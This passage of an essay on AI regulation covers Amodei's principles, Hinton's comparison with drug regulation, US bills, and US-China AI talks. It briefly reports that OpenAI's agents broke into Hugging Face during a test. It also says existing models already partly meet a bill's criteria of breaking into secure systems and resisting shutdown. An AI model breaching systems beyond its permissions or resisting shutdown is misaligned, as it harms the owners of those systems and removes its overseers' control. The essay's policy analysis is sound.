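Karpf wrote before Amodei published his five principles, which would make evaluators and audits compulsory. In the November essay, Amodei says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", in a passage Mowshowitz quotes. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm from their carelessness even if they obeyed the rules. So it is no longer accurate to say he wants the industry to regulate itself. But Karpf's question about pay still applies to compulsory evaluators. A regulator could resolve much of it by choosing the evaluators and paying them from a charge on the companies.

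Bostrom and colleagues warn that a vote among those able to carry out a project may be biased, because people who thought it harmful may never have developed the ability to do it. A joint decision by frontier AI companies would leave out nearly everyone who had refused on principle to build advanced AI.

### What would an agency like the drug regulator do?

The agency Hinton proposes would require "very good statistical evidence" of a model's net benefit before its release. He told The Guardian, in remarks reproduced by Tom's Guide, that technology companies want AI to be treated as thalidomide was. Companies sold that drug, it caused severe birth defects, and victims then sued.

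The history of thalidomide supports him. The manufacturer sold the drug widely in Europe. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept refusing to approve it because she found the evidence of safety inadequate, and far fewer children suffered there. An official who had no stake in the product and could block it did better than the company or the courts.

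But a drug's direct harm is mostly limited to the people who take it and, as with thalidomide, their unborn children. A trial on a few thousand patients will reveal most of the common side effects. An AI model can harm people who never use it, even before its release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and requiring approval before sale would not have prevented that. Amodei's principles are stricter than Hinton's comparison here because they cover training and internal use. Tests also cannot measure the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened the way a trial measures the chance of a side effect. For superintelligence, Hinton has called for a ban, which goes further than requiring approval.

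Drug regulators are also sometimes too cautious, as when they blocked human trials of a strep A vaccine for decades. They have an incentive to err this way because the public can see the victims of a bad drug but not the people who died waiting for a good one. An AI regulator would probably share this bias. That would be harmful for a model that helps doctors, but useful for one that might escape control, because AI companies are strongly biased in the other direction.

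### Where does the American government stand?

President Trump rejected a slowdown soon after Amodei's September essay, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto of the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" but said "we have to watch it". He opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. His administration has also opposed rules at home. In February it told the Utah Senate that a Republican legislator's AI safety bill was "unfixable", and the Senate did not pass it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

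Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. In November they won at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a Trump veto. Some Republicans want AI rules, and one co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety.

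The new Congress may consider the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from the summer that would apply to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would require incident reports and independent audits, and let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Officials might find it hard to prove that a catastrophe is imminent. The summer bill would also have stopped states from adding their own duties on audits and incident reporting. On 19 November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

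The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, break into secure systems and resist being shut down. Existing models already do some of this, so the law's scope would depend heavily on how many of these criteria a model had to meet.

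Congress had passed neither bill by the start of December 2026. The main national commitment was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that technology companies signed in September.

### And the Chinese government?

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI, but they have not agreed to limit it. In September they announced a dialogue on its risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House called these the "Super Intelligence" dialogue and channel because Trump dislikes the word "artificial", while the Chinese text says AI. The American name therefore does not mean that the talks are specifically about machines that surpass people.

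Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the next exchange would happen by November. Neither government appears to have announced a formal session by 1 December, but Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, said afterwards that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA notes that no written statement included this agreement. The agreement would also do nothing to slow the training of more powerful models. Bessent added that it would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, and that American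 limits on chip sales were getting tighter (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

In public, China has been more willing than the United States to discuss joint safety measures. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasts the two leaders in its headline. But Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and protect an American monopoly.

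The newspaper has a point, because Amodei wants America to seek China's cooperation while denying it advanced chips. If both countries slowed down equally, China would stay behind. He can reply that America is more likely to accept a slowdown if it has a comfortable lead. Both arguments are probably right, which makes an agreement difficult. China might want access to chips in return for restraint, but both parties in Congress are trying to restrict chip sales further. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

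### Would an agreement remove the excuse?

Hinton's excuse and the careful-leader argument both assume that someone else will do the work anyway. That assumption would be false during a halt that bound every capable company and country and that inspectors could verify. A researcher who broke the halt could not claim that he made no difference, and a careful company would not need to keep working to stay ahead of others.

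A slowdown under Amodei's five principles would only delay the technology, so it would still matter who leads, though it might matter less. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 15% if a careful company leads and 25% if a careless one does. A law that lowered the risk to 10% in either case would reduce it more than putting the careful company in front, and would not depend on that company winning or staying careful.

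Some of Amodei's reasons for building AI would still apply even if all developers stopped. Besides the danger from authoritarian states, he cites the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely. If he would oppose even the universal pause that Mowshowitz asked him about, then the claim that somebody else will build AI is only part of his case, and he also has to show that the benefits justify the risk.

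A company that says it must race because its rivals will not stop should lobby for a law that stops them all.

Hinton's excuse is about work he has already done, so a treaty in 2027 could not make it false. When he talked to Bostrom in 2015, there was no agreement to join, and he could not have created one alone. But he was already famous and could have called for an agreement then, eight years before he began to warn the public.
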